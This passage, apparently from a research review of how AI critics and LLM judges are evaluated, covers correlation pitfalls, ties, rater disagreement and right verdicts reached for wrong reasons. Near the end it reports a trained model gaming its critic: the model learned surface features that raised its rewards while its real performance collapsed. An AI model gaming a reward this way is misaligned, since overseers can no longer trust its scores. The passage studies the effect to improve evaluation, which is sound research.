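Five models are also too few to show that the columns disagree. Five models can be ranked in only 120 ways, so only a perfect match or an exact reversal would pass the usual 5% significance test, and even a ρ of 0.9 would fail.

The columns also differ partly because the subjective one doesn't cover corrections to mathematics and code. GPT-3.5-turbo is second on the objective score partly because 64% of its corrections there passed, 14 points more than Claude-instant-1's.

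A fairer test is to compare the columns within one dimension. When the models compare two answers, their ranking by preference accuracy is nearly the same as their ranking by GPT-4's marks for their explanations, with a ρ of about 0.94. When they assess one answer, the ρ between the rankings for ratings and explanations is 0.77. So a model that rates single answers well is usually good at explaining what is wrong with them, but less reliably than when it compares two. Both figures are based on averages for whole models, so they don't measure how often a good rating comes with a good explanation.

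### A narrow range lowers the score

The same effect applies to the answers themselves. Suppose a critic's rating is the human rating plus a random error. If s is the standard deviation of the human ratings, which measures how spread out they are, and e is the standard deviation of the errors, then

r = s / √(s² + e²).

If the typical size of the critic's errors (e) is 1.5 points and the spread in answer quality (s) is 2, the correlation is 0.80. If the researchers keep only answers of similar quality, so that s falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.55, even though the critic's errors are no larger.

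CriticEval (Lan et al.) shows this drop, with average correlations of 21.93 for low-quality answers, 23.10 for medium and 20.62 for high, compared with 35.75 for all answers together. These averages may not cover the same set of models, because none of the four can be reproduced from the full results in the appendix. The appendix gives each model's correlations both by quality level and overall, which allows a cleaner comparison.

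| Model | All answers | Low quality | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 63.5 | 53.6 | 61.8 | 50.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 58.6 | 46.7 | 43.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen-72B | 42.6 | 25.8 | 23.7 | 7.6 |
| Average of the 13 models | 37.9 | 24.4 | 25.9 | 20.2 |

The correlation does drop, and by much more for some models than for others. Qwen-72B can roughly separate good answers from bad ones but can hardly rank the good ones. For choosing between several decent answers, the 7.6 is more informative than the 42.6.

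Lan and colleagues were surprised that the average correlation was lower for low-quality answers than for medium ones. They suggest that people rate very bad answers near 1 while models rate them higher. But rating all the bad answers too high wouldn't by itself change their order. A more likely reason is that when most of the human ratings are near 1, there is little order for a critic to match.

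The correlations look strange for fully correct answers. GPT-4-turbo gets 16.84 on these, while Baichuan2-13B gets 57.15, despite a correlation of −6.7 over all answers. Baichuan2-13B is probably not the better judge of correct answers. Presumably nearly all of these answers have high human ratings, so a few one-point differences decide the result. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model and the human experts both gave marks close to the maximum, leaving little variation to rank.

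Researchers can also raise a correlation by including answers that vary more in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. When each prompt had four reasonable answers, GPT-5's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Adding one deliberately bad answer per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

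Deliberately choosing samples with a wide range of scores can raise the measured agreement with human ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) picked 300 samples for human rating from the low, middle and high thirds of the models' scores. It states that its agreement figures therefore benefit from "a deliberately widened score range".

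### Individual answers and whole systems

A critic that is unreliable on single answers can still be very good at ranking the systems that wrote them. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) measured both abilities in *CRITIQUELLM*. They had GPT-4 write critiques using a reference answer, then rewrite them for other settings, such as comparing two answers or working without a reference. They trained a small model, CritiqueLLM, on the results. The explanations in the training data also improved the model's ratings. Without them, its correlation with human ratings of individual answers fell from 0.555 to 0.509.

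The test data came from AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, and contained 3,200 answers from eight models. For the text-level correlation, Ke and colleagues correlated the critic's ratings with human ratings across the answers to each question, then averaged the correlations over all questions. For the system-level correlation, they averaged the critic's ratings and the human ratings for each model, then correlated the two sets of averages.

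| Critic | Had a reference answer? | Text level: Pearson | Text level: Spearman | System level: Pearson | System level: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.629 | 0.583 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.523 | 0.494 | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| CritiqueLLM | Yes | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| CritiqueLLM | No | 0.366 | 0.352 | 0.954 | 0.976 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Yes | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.854 | 0.929 |

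GPT-4 ranked all eight systems in the same order as humans did, although its ratings of individual answers were often inaccurate. This is mostly because each system's score is an average over about 400 answers, so random errors in the ratings largely cancel out. If random error is typically 1.5 points on a single answer, it is about 0.075 points on an average of 400. Even Baichuan2-13B, with a text-level correlation of only 0.2, ranked the systems nearly correctly. Errors that consistently favour one system, such as a bias toward its style, don't cancel out.

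Ranking eight systems is also a coarse test. A critic that swaps two neighbours and gets everything else right has a ρ of 0.976 and a τ of 0.929, exactly the figures for GPT-4 and CritiqueLLM without a reference. Ke and colleagues correctly describe the two as comparable at system level, but GPT-4 is well ahead at text level, with 0.523 against 0.366, a difference that the system-level test was too easy to reveal.

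A correlation pooled across prompts can overstate how well a critic ranks answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's experiment, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the reference scores was 0.47 across all prompts but only 0.27 within a prompt. Some prompts get low scores whichever model answers them, and a critic can match that pattern without knowing which of four answers to the same prompt is best. About 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings was between prompts.

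To see what this meant in practice, Landesberg had GPT-5's ratings choose one of the four answers and calculated

recovery = (quality of the chosen answer − quality of a random answer) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random answer),

using averages over all prompts. GPT-5's choices achieved a recovery of 21%. They picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, not much above the 25% expected from guessing among four.

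Landesberg repeated the test with five other critics on 500 prompts. The correlation within prompts was lower than the pooled correlation for every critic, but recovery varied. For GPT-5.2, the pooled correlation was 0.87, the correlation within prompts was 0.70, and recovery was 69%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same figures were 0.31, 0.23, and 19%. Landesberg accepts pooled correlation for comparing models across many prompts and objects only to using it as evidence that a critic can pick the best answer to a single prompt.

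### Ties

Ties caused much of GPT-5's trouble. It could use any number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20. It gave equal ratings to 67% of the pairs of similar answers, while the reference scores tied on 16%. When several answers share the top rating, the choice among them is random. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the critic rates them all the same, the chosen answer will be worth 0.74 on average.

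Correlation coefficients differ in how they handle ties. Spearman's gives tied answers the average of the ranks they would have taken. The usual version of Kendall's, tau-b, has a smaller denominator when there are ties, so they lower a critic's score less than they otherwise would. Suppose people rank five answers without ties, and a critic correctly rates the worst answer lowest and gives the other four the same rating. Its tau-b is 4/√(10 × 4), or 0.63. A critic that correctly rates the best answer highest and ties the rest also gets 0.63, although only this second critic's ratings can be used to pick the best answer.

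One remedy is to ask the model to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, this cut GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. So GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better even when its ratings didn't show it. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than rating each answer once.

Ties also make the result depend on small choices in the analysis. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared model ratings of summaries with ratings from three experts on a scale of 1 to 5. For one critic and one group of summaries, Spearman's coefficient was 0.49 with the median rating for each summary and 0.60 with the mean. Medians of whole-number ratings produce many more ties than means do.

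### When people disagree

If human raters disagree, even a perfect critic can't have a correlation of 1 with them. In CriticEval, the annotators' average correlation with one another was 0.79. If their differences are independent random errors of equal size, a critic that knew the true rating would have a correlation of √0.79, or 0.89, with any one annotator. Its correlation with the average of three annotators could reach about 0.96, because averaging removes some of the error.

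A model can agree with people better than they agree with each other and still be no better a judge than they are. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* found that a model matched the average of 16 experts more closely than single experts matched one another, but an average is easier to match than one expert's ratings. A fairer comparison would set each expert against the average of the other 15. Averaging can make ratings much more reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of one person's ratings was only about 0.5, but averaging over the raters raised it to an acceptable level.

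Elangovan and colleagues point out a worse problem, which is that disagreement between people can hide a model's mistakes. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the ratings themselves, adjusted for chance. For the relevance of summaries, the experts' alpha was 0.40 and Mistral Large's alpha with the experts' median was 0.38, so the model looked about as good as a person. On the summaries where the experts disagreed most, the model looked better than a person, with an alpha of 0.32 compared with the experts' −0.09. Where all three experts agreed, the model's alpha was 0.43 and theirs was 1.00. In a simulation, even random ratings could seem to match human ratings better than people matched each other, if people disagreed about enough of the items.

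The 1.00 is a slightly unfair standard because the researchers chose those summaries for the experts' agreement, and a fourth expert wouldn't have matched them every time. But 0.43 is low for cases that three experts found clear, and a single overall figure would not have shown this.

Their results also show how much rank correlation and agreement can differ in real data. For relevance, the critic G-Eval had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the experts, which many researchers would call moderate, but an alpha of 0.25, which they would normally reject. Mistral Large never gave a 1 for coherence and almost never gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of summaries. This mismatch is not visible in its Spearman correlation of 0.56.

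Switching to another coefficient doesn't always reveal more. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found broadly similar patterns with Pearson's r and two measures of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and kappa, but none of them did much to explain why models and people disagreed. A plot of the two sets of ratings, like the one that showed Mistral's missing 1s and 5s, is often more useful.

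### How high is high enough?

A critic can pass a significance test without being good. Lan and colleagues use the common threshold of p < 0.05, which means that a critic with no ability would get a correlation that far from zero less than 5% of the time. To pass, a Pearson correlation has to reach about 0.36 with 30 answers but only about 0.06 with 1,000, and a critic with a correlation of 0.06 is useless for most purposes.

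Confidence intervals are more informative, especially for comparing two critics. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.145 to 0.405 for Llama and 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen. These overlap too much to show which model is better. The intervals for average absolute error were 25.7 to 29.9 points for Llama and 17.0 to 20.5 for Qwen. These don't overlap, so Qwen's ratings were clearly closer to the human ones.

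Published correlations vary too much to provide a standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared models with medical experts and found correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The studies used different tasks, and ten used Pearson's coefficient while three used Spearman's, so a model with a correlation of 0.8 in one study isn't necessarily a better critic than a model with 0.6 in another.

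Some researchers set a threshold anyway. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80, then checks whether the model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) rejects a model only if its squared correlation with people is below 0.2, which means a correlation below about 0.45. The threshold can be this low because the method uses a small set of human ratings to correct a much larger set of model ratings, so even a mediocre model can reduce the number of people needed.

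In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.47, which would just pass that second test, even though the ratings were poor for choosing between answers. Landesberg estimates that a critic needs a correlation of about 0.4 within each prompt to get half of the possible improvement from choosing between answers.

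## Whether a correct verdict means a good critique

A verdict score is evidence of a critique's quality only if critics who reach the right verdict have usually found the right fault. Critique B of the pens answer reaches the right verdict for a false reason, so it gets full marks. Critique C finds the real flaw but reaches the wrong verdict, so it gets none, even though it would be more useful to anyone trying to correct the price of the pens.

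### A human check of CriticBench

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, tested how often this happens on the later CriticBench, by Lin and colleagues. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write an analysis and a verdict for the answer to each of 100 competition mathematics problems from that benchmark. Graduate students in scientific and technical subjects then judged the critiques.

| | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict | Total |
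|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

The critic's accuracy was 81.3%, but 26.0 percentage points of that came from low-quality critiques, so only 68% of the critiques with correct verdicts were high quality. Of those with incorrect verdicts, 78% were high quality. A wrong verdict therefore seems to be a slightly better sign of a good critique than a right one.

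That odd result comes from the definition of quality, which changes with the verdict.

| The answer is | The verdict is | The critique is low quality if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Wrong" | It misses the true error |
| Right | "Right" | It claims that some step has an error |
| Wrong | "Right" | It points out an error, contradicting its verdict |
| Right | "Wrong" | It confirms every step, contradicting its verdict |

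The students checked critiques with correct verdicts against the facts, but checked those with incorrect verdicts only for self-contradiction. A critique that praised every step of a wrong answer would therefore count as high quality, while critique C, which found the flaw, would count as low quality. The 78% is weak evidence of good critiques, because it means only that most wrong verdicts came with an analysis that agreed with them.

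The sample is also small, and its exact size is unclear. Percentages like 55.3 can't come from 100 critiques. The smallest number that fits all four cells is 123, split into 68, 18, 32 and 5. If that is the sample size, only 23 verdicts were incorrect, and chance could easily produce a gap of ten points. The 68% would come from 100 critiques, so the true share of poor critiques behind correct verdicts could be from about 24% to 42%.

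In Tang and colleagues' table, verdict scoring passes 86% of low-quality critiques as high quality. Low-quality critiques made up 30.1% of all critiques, and low-quality critiques with a correct verdict made up 26.0%. Their summary gives the pass rate as about 30%, but that is the share of all critiques that were low quality.

The study tested one critic on one kind of mathematics, and its description doesn't report how often the students agreed. It is decent evidence that a capable critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons perhaps a third of the time, but it provides almost no evidence about the quality of critiques with wrong verdicts. Tang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark should score the correction a critique leads to instead of its verdict.

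### Two options are easy to guess

Some of these lucky verdicts are what anyone would expect from a choice between two labels. Suppose a critic has accuracy a when choosing between two answers, and that it judges some pairs properly and flips a coin on the rest. Half of its coin flips come out wrong, and those are its only errors, so lucky verdicts are as common as errors, at 1 − a. As a share of the correct verdicts, they make up

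(1 − a) / a.

At 75% accuracy this is a third, and at 90% it is a ninth.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports rates of about this size. It uses data from HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which people chose the better answer and wrote down why. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critic's arguments with the human ones. Critiques were flawed for 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those from a small model trained to compare answers.

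When models had to solve mathematics problems instead of judging answers, correct results almost never came with invalid reasoning, because bad reasoning seldom reaches the one right answer among many wrong ones. A critic marking an answer right or wrong has only two options, which may be why the problem appeared in RealCritic even though the subject was mathematics. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar disconnect in a small set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the quality of a model's reasoning was essentially unrelated to whether its prediction matched the court's decision.

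Incorrect verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques in the HelpSteer3 test. This result is more believable than RealCritic's 78%, because the test used the same standard for a good critique whether the verdict was correct or not. But the test's design partly explains the result, since the human reasons are mostly about why the winner won, and a critic that picked the loser is unlikely to list them. The result still suggests that when models compare answers, critics like B are common and critics like C are rare.

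Guessing doesn't explain everything. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each pair, using the human comments where there were any. Gemini then judged whether a critic's explanation captured those reasons. The table shows five critics with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3. The last column uses the formula above.

| Critic | Accuracy of verdicts | Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons | Expected from coin flips |
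|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 33.9% |

RRM-32B gives the wrong reasons far more often than a critic that guesses when unsure. It has probably learned cues that correlate with human preferences but don't cause them, such as tidy formatting. GPT-5-thinking gives the wrong reasons much less often than the guessing critic, so many of its wrong verdicts probably weren't guesses. Some may have come from careful reasoning that led to a different verdict from the human label.

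These rates depend heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references, graded the critiques and was also one of the critics tested. It had the lowest rate of wrong reasons, 5.6%, but that result is best ignored because it graded its own critiques.

### Rationale consistency

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the comparison with human reasons into a finer score called rationale consistency. They compute it with a tool called MetaJudge.

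The researchers started with 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, split equally among coding, science, general chat and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 turned the human comments on each pair into a checklist of separate points, dropping vague remarks and merging duplicates. The researchers kept only pairs with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37. The critic lists its own reasons, most important first, before giving its verdict. Every critic must give the same number of reasons, for example five, so that none can score higher just by listing more.

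Next, a grader (Qwen3 Plus in the main experiment) compares the two lists. It scores each match from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the critic made the same point with the same key evidence, and 0 means that the critic missed it, contradicted it or mentioned it only vaguely. Each of the critic's reasons can count towards only one human reason. Without this rule, a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" might match half the checklist. Out of all the pairings the rule allows, MetaJudge uses the one with the highest total, S. The final score is the average over all pairs of answers of

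S / (number of human reasons).

If a checklist has four points and the critic's best matches score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, then S is 2.25 and the critic gets 0.56 for that pair.

One example compares critiques by two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. A user asked for adverts for something called Tips, with the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The human checklist had four points: answer A left out the name Tips, used hashtags, and went over 100 characters, while answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both models correctly preferred B. o3's critique made three of the four points and scored 75%. o3-mini's critique praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which described the adverts as under 100 characters. It did not check their lengths, and it scored 0%.

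Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across the 19 models they tested. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro also had similar accuracy, but Flash's rationale consistency was much lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means a model that hides its real goals during training. Nothing in this experiment shows a model hiding anything, and o3-mini's reasons look more like carelessness.

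The score also measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize false criticisms. A critic that makes three of the points humans made and invents two faults gets the same score as one that makes those three points and adds two real faults the humans didn't mention.

### Whose reasons count

Wang and colleagues checked their score in two ways. First, they replaced the grader with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of scores matched closely, with an R² (the square of Pearson's correlation) of 0.983 and a typical difference of 0.006. A difference that small almost certainly comes from comparing averages for whole models, so it doesn't show that the graders agreed on individual critiques. Second, they built another test from 207 pairs of creative writing samples, with different annotators. The models ranked similarly on both tests, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85.

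Neither check addresses the main objection, that the human reasons aren't the only valid ones. Both graders used the same checklists, so a critic that found a flaw the annotators had missed got no credit from either.

The advert example shows how this can go wrong. The user wrote only "count limit 100", and the annotators assumed this meant characters. If the user meant words, answer A was within the limit, since its four adverts total about 65 words. In that case, one of the three points that o3 earned was a mistake.

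The checklists don't come from just one person, which helps a little. In the worked examples, GPT-5 merged comments from three evaluators and dropped points on which they contradicted each other. But the merged list isn't always sound. One checklist includes the criticism that an answer failed to refute a claim that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised a minister, even though the answer explained that the minister may have called himself "mesmerized", a metaphor rather than a claim of hypnosis. A critic that defended the answer on this point would have lost marks despite having a decent case.

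So a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasons are bad. The score would be easier to interpret if a second group of people wrote their own reasons for the same pairs and were scored the same way, since they would surely fall well short of 1 too. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is more reliable because both were scored against the same imperfect checklists.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) assesses a critic's reasons without a reference explanation, so the score does not depend on one set of human comments. But the grader must then decide alone whether a reason is sound.

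### Training on verdicts makes the reasons worse

Verdict scores do more harm as a training target than as a measurement. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a model that compares answers. They rewarded the first for a correct verdict. For the second, they multiplied that reward by a score for the model's reasons, which was higher if the reasons that matched human ones came early in the list.

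| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 24% |
| Verdicts only | 21% | 17% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37% | 25% |

The two versions earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts during training, so the verdicts alone would not have revealed how much their reasons differed. When the model was trained only on verdicts, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% before training to 62% afterwards. When it was also rewarded for its reasons, the share was close to zero.

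The improvement from 25% to 37% is partly due to training and testing on the same source, because the training checklists also came from HelpSteer3. On creative writing, the model trained on reasons was barely better than the untrained one. Training on verdicts alone did damage on both HelpSteer3 and creative writing.

Rewarding only the reasons didn't work either. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, which is the fault in critique C.

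A critic's bad reasons can also harm the model it helps to train. Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks of verdict accuracy, to supervise two copies of the same small model. The copy supervised by Qwen3-14B kept improving. The other copy's rewards also kept rising, but its actual performance collapsed, as one would expect if it had learned to produce the surface features that RRM-32B rewarded. The comparison included only two critics, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

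Training a model to give better reasons doesn't always improve its verdicts. Wang and colleagues saw gains, with their larger model's average over two benchmarks rising from 80.3% to 84.6%. *EnGRICH* later tested two base models on seven benchmarks and found no improvement. Training with rationale consistency averaged 65.9% and 66.6%, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% for training on verdicts only. The method was at a disadvantage in this test because it needs human comments, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples. EnGRICH's own method, which learns to write checklists for the remaining examples, averaged 69.2% and 70.3%.

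### Knowing that an answer is bad without saying why

So far, critics' verdicts have been better than their reasons. A critic can also be better at sensing that something is wrong than at explaining it, which matters for people who rely on critiques to check work they can't fully check themselves.

Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure a model's verdicts and critiques on the same scale. The model writes two answers to a question. To test its verdicts, the researchers keep the answer it rates as less likely to be flawed. To test its critiques, they have it criticise both answers, ask a person to rate how serious each valid criticism is, and keep the answer with the less serious criticism. If the answers chosen by verdict are better on average, the model's verdicts draw on more information about the flaws than its critiques contain.

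For summaries and logic puzzles, selecting answers by the model's verdicts gave better results than selecting them by its critiques. The reverse was true for addition problems and reading comprehension questions. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, so there was no sign that increasing model size alone would close it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. The critiques get help from the person, who throws out invalid ones, so a model can try a criticism it has little confidence in. The verdicts may benefit from clues that no critique would mention. For example, Saunders and colleagues suspect that a model could recognise the writing style of an annotator whose summaries tended to have flaws.

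McAleese and colleagues looked for the same gap in code. They had expected their tampering classifier to measure what a model "knows" and so set an upper limit on the critic's performance. They tentatively abandoned this idea because critics caught about 54% of the planted bugs on which the classifier was most confidently wrong. The classifier's scores also predicted the critics' performance poorly.

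The 54% is hard to interpret without the critics' success rate on the remaining code. If that rate was also about 54%, the classifier's confidence didn't help predict which bugs a critic would find. If it was 90%, the classifier and the critics had trouble with many of the same bugs. Either way, a model's critique can identify bugs that its verdict misses.

### The case for scoring verdicts anyway

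Scoring verdicts takes few resources and is repeatable. Measuring rationale consistency requires written comments from people, one model to split them up and another to match them. Wang and colleagues say the need for good human annotations limits how far their method can scale.

Critics with more accurate verdicts also tend to give better reasons. Wang and colleagues found this across their 19 models, and the results from Lai and colleagues agree. Lai and colleagues' HelpSteer3 results cover 15 critics, not counting Gemini 3 Pro and the critics they trained themselves. Across these 15, the Spearman correlation between a critic's accuracy and the share of its correct verdicts with sound reasons is about 0.75. Verdicts alone can therefore separate strong critics from weak ones quite well.

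Choosing a critic by its accuracy works much less well when the candidates have similar accuracy. Six of those 15 critics have accuracies between 74.1% and 76.5%, but they give the wrong reasons for 12% to 59% of their correct verdicts. The most accurate of the six, GPT-OSS-120B, does so for 38%. Choosing a model that reasons at length before answering isn't reliable either. Lai and colleagues report that such models give fewer wrong reasons, and this holds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on all three benchmarks in its thinking mode.

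An easy improvement is to require a verdict that is harder to guess, like the step number in ProcessBench. If the fault has no step number, someone has to read the reason given for the verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores findings by their reasons, because on its task a model can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason.

A score can still include the verdict. Lai and colleagues also report the share of all cases in which both the verdict and the reasons were right. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5-thinking gets 67.1% and RRM-32B gets 30.6%, though their verdict accuracies differ by only 1.3 points.

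## GPT-4 as the grader of a critique's text

From 2023, researchers often had GPT-4 judge a critique's reasons because it cost far less than a human grader. GPT-4's scores depend on how the researchers word the prompt and on whether GPT-4 could have answered the original question itself.

### From prompt to score

A grading prompt usually contains the question, the answer, the critique and a description of what makes a critique good. Some prompts add a reference critique or a known error, which tends to make the marks more reliable. The grader either gives the critique a mark, such as 5 out of 7, or picks the better of two critiques of the same answer.

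In CriticEval, the grader writes its reasons before its mark. A language model generates text in order, and each token can depend only on what comes before it, so this order lets the reasons influence the mark instead of only justifying it afterwards. The order matters less for newer models that reason privately before they reply.

*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that falls between the two formats. The grader, Claude Opus 5, sees an image, a question about it and five critiques in random order, with the writers' names replaced by the letters A to E. It gives each critique four marks from 1 to 5, for visual evidence, specificity, choice of criteria and usefulness, and then an overall mark. It gives no written reasons, but the first four marks can influence the overall one.

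Choices between two critiques usually become a win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

A critic with four wins, four ties and two losses gets 60%. One that ties every comparison gets 50%, as does one that wins half and loses half.

*EnGRICH* uses similar arithmetic when GPT-5.5 compares revised answers with a fixed set of older ones. GPT-5.5 judges each pair in both orders, and a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. *EnGRICH* averages the two scores, so an answer that wins in one order and ties in the other gets 0.75. The prompt lets GPT-5.5 call an answer "slightly" or "significantly" better, but both count as a win.

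### Shepherd's two prompts

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran an early and detailed test of GPT-4 as a grader of critiques. They trained a small critic at Meta, also called Shepherd, on replies from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on 1,317 critiques by paid annotators. They compared it with Alpaca and SelFee, two models of the same size, and with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

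Each critic assessed 352 answers. Six public datasets supplied 50 each, and the other 52 were answers to Reddit questions posted from June 2022 to June 2023. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it couldn't have included those questions.

GPT-4 first marked every critique separately on this scale.

| Mark | If the answer is wrong, the critique | If the answer is right, the critique |
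|---|---|---|
| 7 | Highlights the main errors and says how to fix them | Confirms it and makes very useful suggestions |
| 6 | Says it is wrong and identifies the main errors | Confirms it and makes useful suggestions |
| 5 | Says it is wrong but misses the main errors | Confirms it and makes less useful suggestions |
| 4 | Gives the right verdict | Gives the right verdict |
| 3 | Is vague, or answers the question itself | Is vague, or answers the question itself |
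| 2 | Gives the wrong verdict | Gives the wrong verdict |
| 1 | Is random text or repeats the answer | Is random text or repeats the answer |

Only a critique with the right verdict can score above 3. Critique A of the pens answer would get about 6. Critique B mistakenly says there are only three packs, but would get 5 because it correctly calls the answer wrong. Critique C finds the real flaw, but would get 2 because it doesn't give the right verdict.

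Wang, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to check the critic's verdict first but to begin its reply with the mark, so it had to do the checking without writing it out. They tried several wordings of the prompt and chose one that gave sensible marks. One sample answer recommended shares, bonds and property as investments with no risk. GPT-4 gave 7 to a critique that said these all carry some risk, and 2 to one that only asked for more detail and examples.

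In the pairwise prompt, GPT-4 chose the critique that identified key errors or made constructive suggestions, or said that neither was significantly better. This criterion is lenient, because a critique could win on its suggestions without finding the error. People made the same comparisons. The table gives Shepherd's percentage win rates against each rival.

| Test set | Alpaca: GPT-4 | Alpaca: people | SelFee: GPT-4 | SelFee: people | ChatGPT: GPT-4 | ChatGPT: people |
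|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 78.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 38.0 |
| FairEval | 90.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| CosmosQA | 82.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| OBQA | 87.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| PIQA | 91.0 | 69.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 66.0 | 43.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.0 | 82.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| CritiqueEval (Reddit) | 92.3 | 86.5 | 51.9 | 68.3 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
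| Published average | 87.0 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 59.7 | 56.0 | 49.6 |

(The 72.4 looks like a mistake, since the seven results above it average 75.1.)

GPT-4 and people agree that Shepherd is far better than Alpaca overall and close to ChatGPT. They agree less on individual test sets. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, GPT-4 clearly preferred Shepherd to ChatGPT, while people preferred ChatGPT. That 23-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 50 items, but it is also the largest of 21 such gaps. GPT-4's scores may slightly favour Shepherd, because the researchers had used GPT-4's scores to choose among the last three candidate versions of the model.

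### Why the absolute marks went wrong

The absolute marks agreed much less closely. The human averages below are calculated from the results for the seven test sets, because the published averages don't match those results. For example, the paper gives ChatGPT an average of 4.59, but ChatGPT's highest result on any test set is 4.56.

| Critic | GPT-4's average mark | People's average mark | Difference |
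|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.69 | 2.82 | 1.87 |
| SelFee | 5.49 | 3.60 | 1.89 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.31 | 1.94 |
| Shepherd | 5.37 | 4.55 | 0.82 |

GPT-4 scored SelFee's critiques slightly higher than Shepherd's, while people scored them almost a point lower. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute this disagreement to SelFee's tendency to make vague suggestions, such as adding more examples to an answer that already has plenty. GPT-4 routinely gave these critiques high marks, but people mostly weren't misled by them.

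That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 graded Alpaca and ChatGPT just as generously, though not Shepherd. Alpaca praised nearly every answer, so its high marks suggest that GPT-4 often missed errors in the answers. A critic that objected to more answers would benefit less from this. The conditions also differed, since people saw the critiques of an answer side by side, while GPT-4 graded them one at a time.

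Wang, Yu and colleagues recommended pairwise comparison, and their results give it some support. In direct comparisons GPT-4 no longer placed SelFee above Shepherd, but it gave Shepherd only 53% of the wins. A win rate also doesn't show whether the winning critique was good. Comparing every pair of critics takes six comparisons per answer for four critics, and 78 for CriticEval's 13 models.

### The grader has to solve the problem too

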